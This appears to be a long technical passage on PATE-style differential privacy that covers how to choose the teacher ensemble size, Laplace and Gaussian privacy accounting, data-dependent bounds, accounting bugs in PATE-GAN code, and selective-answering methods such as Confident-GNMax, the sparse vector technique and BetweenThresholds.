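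When hospitals can't pool their scans, each may train one teacher, so the number of hospitals sets n. *CANAL* (Butt, Feng and Tian, 2026) uses three teachers. A majority among three votes can't withstand enough noise to give useful privacy, so a trusted party averages the teachers' internal features for each query image and adds noise to the average. The paper's privacy accounting covers only a single release, but changing one patient's record can alter that hospital's features on every query image. The privacy loss therefore grows with the number of images, and the stated ε is too low.

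Hospitals that prefer a vote can each divide their own patients among many teachers, but the same guarantee then covers a single patient rather than a whole hospital. If some patients accept weaker privacy, several teachers can train on the same records from those patients. According to *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), using these extra copies to train more teachers generally works better than giving each teacher more data.

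### A procedure for picking n

1. **Count the people.** Each person's records must all go to one teacher, so n can't exceed the number of people.
2. **Work out the margin that the noise requires.** For Laplace noise of scale 20, ten classes and a 1% flip probability, the required lead is 154 votes. Fewer than 154 teachers can't reach it even when they are unanimous. Inputs on which the leading class is ahead by 60% of the teachers need an n of about 257, and those with a 20% lead need 770.
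3. **Train trial teachers on parts of several sizes,** such as the sizes that correspond to 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 teachers. Fifty teachers per size are enough for a first look, since they estimate the share of votes for a class with a standard error of at most seven percentage points.
4. **Predict the accuracy of the noisy vote.** Scale each test input's vote shares up to the full n, apply the flip formula, and average the chance of a correct label over all the inputs.
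5. **Choose the n with the highest predicted accuracy.** If several sizes are about equal, take the largest, because its spare margin can pay for more noise.

Choosing n through trials on the private records also leaks a little information about them. Bao and Bindschaedler cite work by Papernot and Steinke showing that tuned settings can reveal private data. Running the trials on similar public data is safest. Otherwise the owner has to count the trials towards the total privacy loss.

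Once the ensemble is running, the errors on labelled test inputs show whether n was a good choice.

| Observation | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The noisy vote is much less accurate than the noise-free vote | n is too small for the noise | Add teachers or reduce the noise |
| Noise overturns even unanimous votes | n is below the required margin | Add teachers; a better model for each teacher won't help |
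| The noise-free vote gets worse as n rises | Each teacher has too little data | Use fewer teachers, pretrained teachers or neighbour voting |
| Wrong classes win by wide margins | The teachers share the same errors | Improve the teachers or their training labels |

Having too few voters causes the same problem outside classification. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) varied the number of voters from 10 to 100 in a system that answers questions from private documents, with ε fixed at 3. Answers improved on all four quality measures with more voters, because small groups gave too weak a signal to overcome the noise.

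## Adding up the privacy cost of the labels

Every label the student receives reveals a little about the private records, so the data owner needs a single ε that covers all of them. A data-independent bound uses only the noise scale and the number of labels, and holds however the teachers vote. A data-dependent bound also uses the vote counts, and is much lower when the margins are wide.

### The total from the noise alone

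With Laplace noise, the privacy loss per label is at most ε = 2γ, or 0.1 at γ = 0.05. The 2016 paper by Papernot and colleagues twice gives this loss as 0.05 in its text, which contradicts its own theorem.

The flip formula shows that 0.05 is too low a bound on the privacy loss. Suppose one of two classes trails by 150 votes, and changing one record cuts the gap to 148. The trailing class's chance of winning rises from 0.00131 to 0.00144, a factor of 1.094. If that class wins, the privacy loss is the logarithm of this factor, 0.089. The loss approaches 0.1 as the gap widens.

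Simple addition gives a total ε of 10 for 100 labels and 100 for 1,000 labels. Those totals assume the largest possible loss on every label, which is very unlikely. The 2016 paper therefore uses a sharper composition rule, which accepts a small δ in return for a lower ε. Under this rule, T labels have a total of

ε = 4Tγ² + 2γ · √(2T · ln(1/δ)).

For 100 MNIST labels at δ = 10⁻⁵, the two terms are 1.0 and 4.8, so ε is about 5.8. For 1,000 SVHN labels at δ = 10⁻⁶, they are 10 and 16.6, and the paper reports a total of about 26. An ε of 26 allows an output to be about 200 billion times as likely on one dataset as on its neighbour, so it gives no useful protection.

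### Tracking the loss with moments

To get a lower total, Papernot and colleagues used the moments accountant, a method that Google researchers had developed for training models with noise. It starts from the privacy loss of an outcome, which is the logarithm of how much more likely that outcome is on the real data than on a neighbouring dataset. The loss is random because the outcome is random. Its moment of order l is

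α(l) = ln E[exp(l · loss)],

where E means the average over outcomes. A higher order gives more weight to rare, large losses. Moments of the same order add up over the labels, and the total converts to a guarantee by

ε = (α(l) + ln(1/δ)) / l.

The owner can use whichever order gives the lowest ε.

For Laplace noise, the moment of one label is at most 2γ²·l(l + 1), regardless of the votes. With γ = 0.05 and l = 8, this bound is 2 × 0.0025 × 72 = 0.36. Applying the bound directly to 100 labels gives a total ε of 5.3 at l = 5, slightly lower than the 5.8 from the composition rule.

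### How a wide margin lowers the cost

The data-dependent bound, Theorem 3 in the 2016 paper, relies on the fact that if the leading class is almost certain to win on the real data, it is almost certain to win on every neighbouring dataset too. Seeing it win therefore reveals very little.

1. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. On a neighbouring dataset, some other class therefore wins with a probability of at most 0.001105, and the leading class wins with a probability of at least 0.998895.
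2. If the leading class wins, the observer has seen an outcome whose probability is 0.999 on one dataset and at least 0.998895 on the other. The privacy loss is at most 0.000105, almost a thousand times less than the limit of 0.1.
3. If another class wins, the loss can be as large as 0.1, but this happens only once in 1,000 draws.
4. Averaging over the two cases gives the bound on the moment:

α(l) ≤ ln[ (1 − q) · ((1 − q)/(1 − e^(2γ)·q))^l + q · e^(2γl) ].

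At order 8, the two terms inside the logarithm are 0.99984 and 0.00223. They add up to 1.00207, so the moment is at most about 0.002. The data-independent bound for the same label is 0.36.

The saving shrinks quickly as the vote gets closer:

| Flip probability q | Data-dependent moment, order 8 | Data-independent moment, order 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
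| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

At q = 0.1 the data-dependent bound is still almost 50% lower than the data-independent bound, but at q = 0.2 it gives no improvement. The accountant uses the smaller of the two bounds for each label, so the privacy loss it records for a close vote never exceeds the data-independent bound.

The theorem also requires q to be below 1/(e^(2γ) + 1), which is 0.475 for γ = 0.05. The flip formula gives only an upper limit on q, so the bound must not fall as q rises. The proof shows this only for q below this threshold.

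In the earlier example, 200 of 250 teachers read a digit as a 7 and 50 read it as a 1. The flip probability is at most 0.0024, and the moment at order 8 is about 0.005. About 70 such labels use as much of the privacy budget as one label on which the teachers split evenly. If 90 of 100 labels had votes like this and the other ten were even splits, the even splits would account for almost 90% of the total. Skipping inputs that split the teachers evenly is therefore an obvious way to save privacy.

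### Totals for the 2016 students

The next table compares the totals for the 2016 experiments, all with γ = 0.05. Adult is the census dataset, and Diabetes is a set of hospital records used to predict readmission. Where the paper does not work out a composition total, the table gives the result of the paper's formula.

| Dataset | Labels | δ | Simple addition | Composition rule | Data-dependent |
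|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 5.8 | 2.04 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 25 | 8.03 |
| SVHN | 500 | 10⁻⁶ | 50 | 17 | 5.04 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 26.6 | 8.19 |
| Adult | 500 | 10⁻⁵ | 50 | 16 | 2.66 |
| Diabetes | 500 | 10⁻⁵ | 50 | 16 | 1.44 |

The data-dependent totals are about three to eleven times lower than those from the composition rule. The three smallest (Diabetes, Adult and MNIST with 100 labels) would have been lower if the team had computed moments above order 8. Converting a moment of order l to ε adds ln(1/δ)/l, which is 1.44 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and order 8, so no total could fall below 1.44, however well the teachers agreed. The Diabetes total is exactly 1.44, so its 500 labels added almost nothing. This term also accounts for at least 1.44 of the 2.04 for MNIST with 100 labels.

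### Gaussian noise and Rényi accounting

Theorem 3 relies on a fixed limit, e^(2γ), on how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. Gaussian noise on its own provides no such limit, so Papernot and colleagues had to redo the analysis for their 2018 paper. They used Rényi differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov, one of the team, had introduced in 2017. Its cost at order λ is the moment of order λ − 1 divided by λ − 1. The moment of 0.36 at order 8 is thus a Rényi cost of 0.045 at order 9. Costs of the same order still add up over the labels, and a total cost of R at order λ converts to

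ε = R + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1).

If one record can change a count by 1, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to that count gives a privacy loss of λ/(2σ²). A changed vote alters two counts, so each label has a privacy loss of **λ/σ²**, regardless of the number of classes. Lebensold and colleagues note that the sensitivity of an arbitrary set of d quantities can grow with √d when each quantity may change. Vote counts avoid this growth because each teacher casts only one vote.

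The winning class is computed from the noisy counts, so publishing it loses no more privacy than publishing all the counts. *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles* (2021) therefore gives the student the noisy counts as "soft" labels, with the same data-independent bound on privacy loss. The data-dependent reduction in that loss does not carry over to soft labels, because it requires one outcome to be almost certain, and no particular set of noisy counts is that likely.

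For m labels, the data-independent total is ε = mλ/σ² + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1). With σ = 40, m = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is smallest at an order λ of about 15, where it is 1.76.

With ten classes and a lead of 150 votes over every rival, Laplace noise of scale 20 and Gaussian noise of σ = 35 both keep the flip probability near 1%. At that σ, the data-independent bounds on total ε are 2.0 for the 100 MNIST labels and 7.5 for the 1,000 SVHN labels. These bounds roughly match the data-dependent Laplace totals of 2.04 and 8.19 without using the votes. The comparison slightly favors Gaussian noise, because it flips close votes more often. At a margin of 50 votes, a single rival overtakes the leader 16% of the time with Gaussian noise, against 9% with Laplace noise.

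Part of the Gaussian advantage comes from the accounting. The 2016 analysis treats each label as one release with ε = 2γ. Treating the two changed counts as separate releases with ε = γ each halves the moment bound, to γ²·l(l + 1). The Laplace totals then fall from 5.3 to 3.6 for MNIST and from about 22 to about 14 for SVHN, which is still well above the Gaussian totals.

Lebensold and colleagues give another bound for Gaussian noise, with δ = 0. (Their theorem as printed omits a logarithm.) For two classes, 250 teachers and σ = 40, the bound gives ε = 0.16 for one label, slightly better than the 0.17 from the Rényi formula at δ = 10⁻⁵. Over 100 labels, however, composing the bound gives a total of about 9, against 1.76 from the Rényi formula, so it suits an owner who releases only a few labels.

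### The data-dependent bound for Gaussian noise

Theorem 6 of the 2018 paper extends the argument about near-certain winners to noise without a fixed limit. Instead of the limit e^(2γ), it uses the noise's own Rényi guarantees at two higher orders, μ₁ and μ₂. If the costs at those orders are ε₁ and ε₂, and the flip probability is at most q, the cost at order λ is at most

(1/(λ − 1)) · ln[ (1 − q) · A^(λ−1) + q · B^(λ−1) ],

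with A = (1 − q) / (1 − (q·e^(ε₂))^((μ₂−1)/μ₂)) and B = e^(ε₁) / q^(1/(μ₁−1)).

A covers the case where the leading class wins. The guarantee at order μ₂ limits the probability that another class wins on a neighbouring dataset, which keeps A close to 1. B covers the rare wins by other classes. Some of these could have a very large privacy loss, but the guarantee at order μ₁ limits the average loss. As both orders grow without limit, the formula becomes the one in Theorem 3.

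The best choice for Gaussian noise is μ₂ = σ·√(ln(1/q)) and μ₁ = μ₂ + 1. With σ = 40 and q = 0.001, equivalent to a lead of about 175 votes over a single rival, μ₂ is about 105. Another class then wins on a neighbouring dataset with a probability of at most 0.00114. At order 9, the bound on the label's privacy loss is 0.00037, compared with the data-independent bound of 0.0056.

The theorem applies only if λ is no larger than μ₁ and q is not too large, and for close votes it can give a worse bound than λ/σ². The team's code calculates a cut-off for q in advance for each σ and λ, and uses λ/σ² as the bound when q is above it.

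The choice of Rényi order matters more when the privacy bound depends on the teachers' votes. The table shows the total ε for 100 labels at σ = 40 and δ = 10⁻⁵, assuming every label has q = 0.001.

| Order λ | Added for δ | Labels, data-independent | Total ε | Labels, data-dependent | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.88 | 0.31 | 3.19 | 0.03 | 2.91 |
| 15 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.76 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
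| 30 | 0.40 | 1.88 | 2.27 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 2.50 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 0.71 |

A higher order reduces the amount added to ε for δ but increases the amount added for each label. With wide margins, each label adds little up to a higher order, so the order with the lowest total rises from 15 to 30, and that total falls by two thirds. As a rule of thumb, Papernot and colleagues suggest an order at which δ accounts for about half of the target ε. For a target of 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, that order is about 12.5.

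The 2018 paper gives a shortcut, Corollary 11, for when the leader's margin Δ over the runner-up and the runner-up's lead over the third class are both much larger than σ. At order λ = Δ/4, the privacy loss for the label is then about e^(−2λ/σ²)/λ. With 5,000 teachers, σ = 100 and a margin of 4,000 votes, the order is 1,000 and the privacy loss is about 0.0008, compared with the data-independent bound of 0.1.

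The shortcut does not help small ensembles. At a margin of 150 and σ = 40, it gives 0.025, which is worse than the data-independent 0.023. It generally starts to help at a margin of about 4σ.

An owner can't use order 1,000 for a whole set of labels either, because privacy costs add up only at a common order, and at order 1,000 each close vote would add 0.1. The few close votes therefore force a lower order for all the others. The 2018 team reported an order of 20.5 for one of its students on Glyph, the 150-class character dataset, and 50 for another.

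The team reports data-independent totals of ε = 8.42 and 10.14 for these two students, with δ = 10⁻⁸. Taking the actual votes into account lowers the totals to 2.03 and 0.837. Both students also used a rule that skips some inputs, so the reduction applies to labels already selected for teacher agreement.

### What the noise guarantees and what the margin shows

The data-independent bound holds for any private dataset, any public input and any set of teachers. Laplace noise of scale 20 limits each label to ε = 0.1, so the owner can state the total before the first vote. The data-dependent bound applies to one run on one dataset. It shows that the labels' privacy loss is smaller than the limit the noise alone guarantees, but wide margins on some inputs don't add any protection for inputs where the teachers disagree.

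An owner who confuses the data-dependent cost with the limit per label might cut the noise because the margins look wide, say from a Laplace scale of 20 to 1. At a margin of 150 votes, the flip probability is still practically zero, and therefore so is the data-dependent cost of 100 such labels. But the limit per label has risen from 0.1 to 2. On scan B, where "healthy" leads "cancer" by 48 votes to 47, changing Jane Smith's record would now move the chance of the label "healthy" from 72% to 28%, compared with 51% to 49% at a scale of 20.

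The accountant would add a large privacy loss if scan B came up, but the owner could state only the data-independent upper limit beforehand. The data-dependent ε is also computed from private votes, so publishing it leaks a little information about them. *A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling* (2023) notes that it needs extra sanitising before it can be compared fairly with data-independent totals.

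### Charging only for doubtful labels

A different kind of accounting uses less of the privacy budget on clear votes and still gives a guarantee that holds for every dataset. Cohen and Lyu (2023), in *The Target-Charging Technique for Privacy Analysis across Interactive Computations*, point out that composing the privacy loss over all the labels limits an ensemble of k teachers to about k² labels at a fixed ε. They count only the doubtful labels instead.

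Their method adds a step to the noisy vote. It computes π, the probability that the noisy vote would return something other than its most likely class. With probability π/(1 + π), capped at one third, it returns a special "boundary" answer instead of a label. The owner sets a limit on boundary answers in advance and stops when the vote reaches it.

For the digit that 200 of 250 teachers read as a 7, the probability π of a boundary answer is at most 0.0024, so 1,000 such inputs would produce at most about two boundary answers. Each boundary answer adds roughly as much privacy loss as 3.5 ordinary labels, and the extra step raises ε per label by up to a third. If the teachers never agreed, the total privacy loss would be about a sixth higher than from composing over all the labels.

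The published output already includes the count of boundary answers, so the count reveals nothing further. The method only helps in long runs, because the number of permitted boundary answers has to exceed about ln(1/δ), which is 12 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An owner who needs only 100 labels has little reason to use it.

Data-dependent accounting has also spread to text generation. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes SubMix and AdaPMixED, two language-model systems that count less privacy loss for outputs on which the models agree.

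### Why the totals are pessimistic

All of these bounds cover the worst case, in which one changed record makes its teacher vote differently on every public input. Papernot and colleagues call their 2016 analysis conservative for this reason. Removing one of 1,000 scans will often leave a teacher's vote unchanged, and a label reveals nothing about a record that affected no vote on that input.

Suppose a record could change its teacher's vote on only five of 100 inputs. With σ = 40 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the data-independent total ε for that record would be 0.38 instead of 1.76. The owner can't claim the lower figure without a proof about how the teacher learns that holds for every possible record. Papernot and colleagues expect that such proofs may be possible for particular learning algorithms. Without them, the analysis can cover any kind of teacher only by making the pessimistic assumption that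 a record could change its teacher's vote on every input.

### Errors in accounting code

Pessimistic bounds protect no one if the code computes them incorrectly. PATE-GAN, a method from 2019, uses a noisy teacher vote to train a generator of synthetic records, with teachers that judge whether a record looks real. Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, examined six public implementations and found mistakes in the noise or the accounting of all of them:

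- Two versions, including the one that the method's authors first released, have no teachers and do not track the privacy loss at all.
- An indexing error in a third version makes its ε much too low.
- Two others leave out a logarithm, which makes their ε several times too high.
- The sixth draws Laplace noise of scale λ, while its accounting assumes a scale of 1/λ. At the setting of λ = 0.001 that Ganev and colleagues used, the noise is a million times too small.

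The PATE-GAN paper defines its parameter λ as the noise scale, but its accounting uses λ in place of γ, which is the inverse of the scale. Ganev and colleagues also found that the paper omits the condition on q from Theorem 3. That omission matters when the noise is light. At γ = 1, a tied vote between two classes has q = 0.5, and the term 1 − e^(2γ)·q becomes −2.7, which is not a valid probability. Ganev and colleagues also note that the original PATE code takes the smallest of three bounds, one of which grows only in proportion to γl, while PATE-GAN takes the smaller of two.

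*PATE-TabTransGAN* (2026), a more recent generator of synthetic tables, replaces PATE-GAN's Laplace noise with Gaussian noise because the older accounting was numerically unstable at small margins. The missing condition is a likely cause of this instability. The newer method uses the 2018 accounting and falls back on the data-independent λ/σ² when the data-dependent formula doesn't apply.

Anyone writing such code can test it on a few hand-computed cases. For Laplace noise with γ = 0.05, the moment of order 8 should be about 0.002 at q = 0.001 and 0.19 at q = 0.1, and it should never exceed 0.36.

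## Skipping inputs on which the teachers disagree

An owner can improve both privacy and accuracy by leaving out public inputs on which the teachers disagree, because these inputs use up the most privacy budget and yield the least reliable labels.

In some of their 2018 experiments, Papernot and colleagues found that students trained on the private labels almost always did better than students trained on the same number of non-private labels. They take this to confirm that labels that use little of the privacy budget are also more likely to be correct.

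The owner needs to add separate noise when deciding which inputs to skip. That decision depends on the private votes, so if the owner just dropped the inputs with close votes, the list of skipped inputs would also reveal something about the records.

### A noisy check before the vote

The 2018 rule, Confident-GNMax ("GNMax" stands for a Gaussian noisy maximum), handles each public input in three steps:

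1. Take the leading class's vote count and add one draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ1.
2. If the result is below a threshold T, return no label. The student discards the input.
3. Otherwise, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ2 to every class's vote count and return the class with the highest total.

The check uses the leading class's count instead of the margin because changing one record can move the count by at most 1 but the margin by 2. At order λ, the check's privacy loss is at most λ/(2σ1²). This bound would be four times as large for a check on the margin with the same noise. Every input adds the privacy loss of the check, including inputs that get no label, but only inputs that pass add the privacy loss of the noisy vote.

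If the leading class has L votes, the input passes with probability

Pr[pass] = Φ((L − T)/σ1),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below z. The table applies this formula to the settings that Papernot and colleagues used with 250 teachers.

| Votes for the leading class | MNIST (T = 200, σ1 = 150) | SVHN and Adult (T = 300, σ1 = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 63% | 40% |
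| 200 | 50% | 31% |
| 150 | 37% | 23% |
| 125 | 31% | 19% |

On SVHN and Adult the threshold is higher than the number of teachers, so even a unanimous vote passes only when the noise raises its count above the threshold. This happens about 40% of the time. An input with 125 votes for its leading class passes 19% of the time, so the filter only partly separates strong agreement from weak.

These settings came from a grid search, and not all of them follow the paper's advice to set the threshold T between 0.6 and 0.8 times the number of teachers. T is 0.8 times that number for MNIST, but 1.2 times for SVHN and Adult and 0.2 times for the character dataset Glyph.

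### Why the check is so noisy

A less noisy check would separate strong votes from weak ones better, but its greater privacy loss would apply to every input. Suppose a pool of 1,000 public inputs contains 700 unanimous votes and 300 even splits between two classes. With 250 teachers, ten classes and σ₂ = 40, the noisy vote adds about 0.00002 to the Rényi privacy loss at order 9 for each unanimous input and 0.0056 for each even split.

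| Strategy | Labels | Share of labels from even splits | Rényi cost at order 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 1,000 inputs | 1,000 | 30% | 1.70 |
| Answer 338 inputs picked at random | 338 | 30% | 0.58 |
| Check with T = 300, σ1 = 200 | 338 | 17% | 0.44 |
| Check with T = 200, σ1 = 50 | 609 | 3% | 1.93 |

The sharp check removes nearly all the even splits, but the 1,000 checks alone have a privacy loss of 1.8, more than answering every input without a check. The soft checks have a total privacy loss of 0.11. Using them yields 338 labels with about a quarter less privacy loss than labeling a random selection of the same size, and roughly half as many worthless labels.

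The privacy budget that the soft check saves depends on how many hard queries the pool contains. With 100 even splits instead of 300, the check uses about as much budget as picking inputs at random, and its only benefit is better labels. For a unanimous vote, the check uses about five times as much budget as the answer, so an owner whose teachers agree on almost everything has little reason to use one.

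### Skipping what the student already knows

Some inputs with strong votes are also a waste of privacy, because a partly trained student would already label them correctly. Interactive-GNMax, from the same 2018 paper, compares the teachers' votes with the student's current predictions. The student gives each class j a probability p_j, and M is the number of teachers:

1. Subtract M·p_j from the vote count of each class j, and take the largest difference.
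2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ1. If the result is at least T, the teachers know something that the student doesn't, so return their noisy vote with noise σ2.
3. Otherwise, if the student's highest probability is above a fixed cut-off, return the student's own prediction as the label.
4. Otherwise, return no label.

The student's predictions need no protection because the student has learned only from public inputs and differentially private labels. The check therefore uses as much of the privacy budget as the confident aggregator's check does, and the third step uses none.

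Suppose 4,500 of 5,000 teachers vote for the letter A, with T = 3,500 and σ1 = 2,000. If the student already gives A a probability of 0.9, the difference is zero and the input passes about 4% of the time. At 0.5, the difference is 2,000 votes and the input passes 23% of the time, and at 0.1 it passes 60% of the time.

Papernot and colleagues say that this order of checks prevents the student from reinforcing a confident mistake, but the noise weakens that protection. If 90% of the teachers choose A, but the student gives B a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.1, the input fails the check 40% of the time. The student then trains on B.

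An untrained student can't make useful predictions, so the 2018 team ran the confident aggregator before the interactive one. *Revisiting Model-Agnostic Private Learning* (2020) studies the same idea in theory, combining PATE with active learning, in which a learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. Without privacy, active learning can sometimes reduce the number of labels needed exponentially. In PATE, saving labels can conflict with preserving privacy, because the most informative inputs often lie near the boundary between classes, where teachers also tend to disagree.

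### Results from 2018

The table compares each student with one trained by the earlier method, which uses Laplace noise and doesn't check whether the teachers agree. Glyph has 5,000 teachers and the other datasets have 250. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained directly on the private data.

| Dataset | T | σ1 | σ2 | Labels | ε | Accuracy | Laplace vote without a check | Not private |
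|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 200 | 150 | 40 | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 100 labels, ε = 2.04, 98.0% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | 300 | 200 | 40 | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 500 labels, ε = 5.04, 82.7% | 92.8% |
| Adult | 300 | 200 | 40 | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 500 labels, ε = 2.66, 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Glyph, confident | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 4,000 labels, ε = 4.3, 72.4% | 82.2% |
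| Glyph, interactive | 3,500 | 1,500, then 2,000 | 100, then 200 | 4,341 | 0.837 | 73.2% | (same) | 82.2% |

Every student had better privacy and accuracy than its Laplace counterpart. The largest gain was on SVHN, where the student received six times as many labels at a slightly lower ε and gained nine percentage points in accuracy. But the comparison changes the noise and adds the check at the same time. The paper reports no student trained with Gaussian noise and without the check, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the check.

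The Glyph figures above come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives a different accuracy and ε for the confident aggregator, 73.5% at ε = 1.02, with roughly 1,300 of 12,000 inputs skipped. That number of skipped inputs fits the table's 10,762 labels, so the text's accuracy and ε may belong to another setting. The table is the better source because it lists the parameters next to the results.

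The text gives just over 10,422 labels for the interactive student instead of 4,341. The smaller number fits the pass probabilities better. The first round produced about 3,400 labels from 6,000 inputs at ε ≈ 0.59. To reach 10,422, about 70% of the 10,000 inputs in the second round would have had to pass, which requires the teachers and the student to differ by about 4,500 votes on a typical input. A student that had already learned from 3,400 labels would not have disagreed that much. The larger number may include inputs on which the student kept its own prediction.

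The pass probabilities for 5,000 teachers show that the confident check removes very few inputs on Glyph. The last column gives a stricter setting that Papernot and colleagues tried on 25,000 inputs.

| Votes for the leading class | T = 1,000, σ1 = 500 | T = 3,500, σ1 = 1,500 | T = 5,000, σ1 = 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100% | 84% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 63% | 25% |
| 2,500 | 99.9% | 25% | 5% |
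| 1,000 | 50% | 5% | 0.4% |

With the first setting, an input almost always gets a label when half the teachers agree. The middle setting, which the team used for the interactive student's first round, filters out many more inputs. The strictest setting removes nearly all the weak votes and half of the unanimous ones. In each case the skipped inputs are not a random sample, so some classes can lose more labels than others.

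Checking whether the teachers agree takes a large part of the privacy budget, a third to a half of it in the interactive experiments. On SVHN, at most 40% of inputs pass the check, so producing 3,098 labels required checking at least about 7,700 inputs. Those checks alone would give an ε of about 2.4, compared with the reported total of 4.96.

### Paying only for the weak votes

Confident-GNMax draws new noise for every check, so the privacy loss from checking grows with the number of inputs. The sparse vector technique avoids most of this loss. It adds noise to the threshold once, reuses that noisy threshold for many inputs, and draws fresh noise only for the quantity it compares with the threshold.

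Suppose 995 of 1,000 inputs clear the noisy threshold. Changing one record lowers the measured quantity by at most 1 on each input, so all 995 would still clear the threshold if its noise were also 1 lower. A Laplace draw that is 1 lower is almost as likely as the original draw. This one shift accounts for all 995 results, and their combined privacy loss is about the same as for a single check. Lowering the threshold makes an input less likely to fall below it, so the owner has to count the privacy loss from each below-threshold result separately and then draw new threshold noise.

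*Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability* (Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta, 2018) describes a method that uses the stability of the teachers' vote to decide whether to label an input. The method computes the input's "distance to instability", the number of records that would have to change before one further change could alter the winner, and adds noise to this distance. If the noisy distance exceeds a threshold, the method releases the exact winner without adding noise to the vote counts. This protects privacy because an input whose winner could change with one record has a distance of zero, and the noise almost never lifts a zero above the threshold. An input that fails the test gets no label, and the method stops after K failures.

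The algorithm as printed uses the margin minus one as the distance, which doesn't fit the privacy proof. The proof requires a distance that changes by at most 1 when a record changes, but moving a vote from the leader to the runner-up changes the margin by 2. Subtracting one from half the margin would fix this.

The method's proven guarantee also requires very large ensembles. For m public inputs and a failure probability β, the number of teachers is

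k = 136 · ln(4mK / min(δ, β/2)) · √(K · ln(2/δ)) / ε.

With m = 1,000, K = 10, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and β = 1%, this gives about 33,000 teachers. The threshold is about 2,400 votes, so an ensemble of 250 teachers would almost never release a label. Worst-case proofs often have large constants, but the growth with K is a separate problem because K is rarely small.

Bassily and colleagues bound K with a counting argument. If each of k teachers is wrong on at most B inputs, the ensemble makes at most kB errors. An input on which more than a third of the teachers are wrong accounts for more than k/3 of those errors, so there are fewer than 3B such inputs. Teachers that are wrong on 5% of the inputs can therefore leave up to 15% of them unstable. That share stays the same as m grows, so K grows in proportion to m, and the required number of teachers grows with √m, as it would without the technique.

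The same problem explains why Papernot and colleagues did not adopt the sparse vector technique. They note that they answer a constant fraction of their queries and that the technique did not seem to reduce the privacy loss. Bassily and colleagues wrongly describe the 2018 PATE method as using it. The survey *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) reports that adding Gaussian noise to every query often works better than the sparse vector technique in this kind of learning, because the noise is more concentrated and the accounting is tighter. *Improving Sparse Vector Technique with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Zhu and Wang, 2020) narrowed the gap with a version that uses Gaussian noise and outperforms the Laplace version.

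### Two thresholds for two classes

BetweenThresholds, an algorithm that Bun, Steinke and Ullman (2016) introduced in *Make Up Your Mind*, refines the technique for yes-or-no questions. It uses a lower and an upper threshold. In an ensemble with two classes, the measured quantity is the number of "yes" votes:

1. Draw Laplace noise of scale 2/ε votes once. Add it to the lower threshold and subtract it from the upper one.
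2. For each query, add fresh Laplace noise of scale 6/ε to the number of "yes" votes.
3. If the result is below the lower threshold, answer "no". If it is above the upper threshold, answer "yes".
4. If the result is between the thresholds, declare the query hard and stop.

A changed record can add a "yes" vote on one query and remove one on another. Moving each threshold one vote towards the other preserves all the clear answers, so a single shift again accounts for all of them. The thresholds must be far enough apart for the noise to leave a gap between them. With thresholds at 3/8 and 5/8 of the votes, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a 1% chance of failure, about 740 teachers can answer 1,000 queries, and about 1,180 can answer a million.

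Those figures cover a run that ends at the first hard query. To continue, the owner has to restart the algorithm with fresh noise, which uses more of the privacy budget. If the ε values of the runs simply add, ten runs within a total ε of 1 get 0.1 each, which raises the requirement to about 8,200 teachers. The number of teachers needed thus depends far more on the number of hard queries than on the total number of queries.

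| Method | Quantity checked | What uses up privacy | Released label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident-GNMax | Votes for the leading class | Every check and every label | Winner of a noisy vote |
| Distance to instability with sparse vector | Margin | Each input that fails the check | Exact winner |
| BetweenThresholds | "Yes" votes (two classes) | Each hard query | The side on which the noisy count falls |

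### Limiting the number of hard queries

Yan (2026), in *Private Prediction via Shrinkage*, makes hard queries rare by using each one to rule out classifiers. The setting is a service that receives unlabelled queries one at a time and must answer every one, so it can't skip hard queries as PATE does. Each teacher chooses a classifier from a fixed class, such as all straight-line boundaries, and there are only two labels:

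1. Split the labelled records among k teachers. Each teacher picks the classifier with the fewest errors on its own records.
2. Answer each query with BetweenThresholds, using 3/8 and 5/8 as the thresholds.
3. If the query is hard, answer with a fair coin flip, and record the query together with the coin's label.
4. From then on, allow only classifiers that agree with all the recorded labels, and let every teacher choose again.

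The restriction in the last step depends only on published answers, so it reveals nothing new about the records.

The bound on hard queries comes from counting the ways the class can label the whole sequence of queries. If the m queries are fixed in advance, the class can produce at most about m^d different sequences of labels, where d is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. A hard query divides the remaining sequences into those that label it "yes" and those that label it "no". With probability at least one half, the coin flip eliminates the larger group. Once a single sequence remains, all the teachers agree on every later query.

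For d = 10 and a million queries, there are at most about 2^200 sequences. Reaching a single sequence therefore takes about 200 successful halvings, or about 400 hard queries on average. Without the shrinking step, there would be 10,000 hard queries if the teachers split on 1% of all queries.

Forcing the teachers to agree with a coin flip adds only a small amount to their error for each hard query, even though the coin flip is often wrong. A query is hard only if a substantial share of the teachers votes each way, so some accurate classifier agrees with the coin flip whichever label it gives. To keep the total added error small over v hard queries, each teacher needs about v² times as many records, which is why the method requires so much data.

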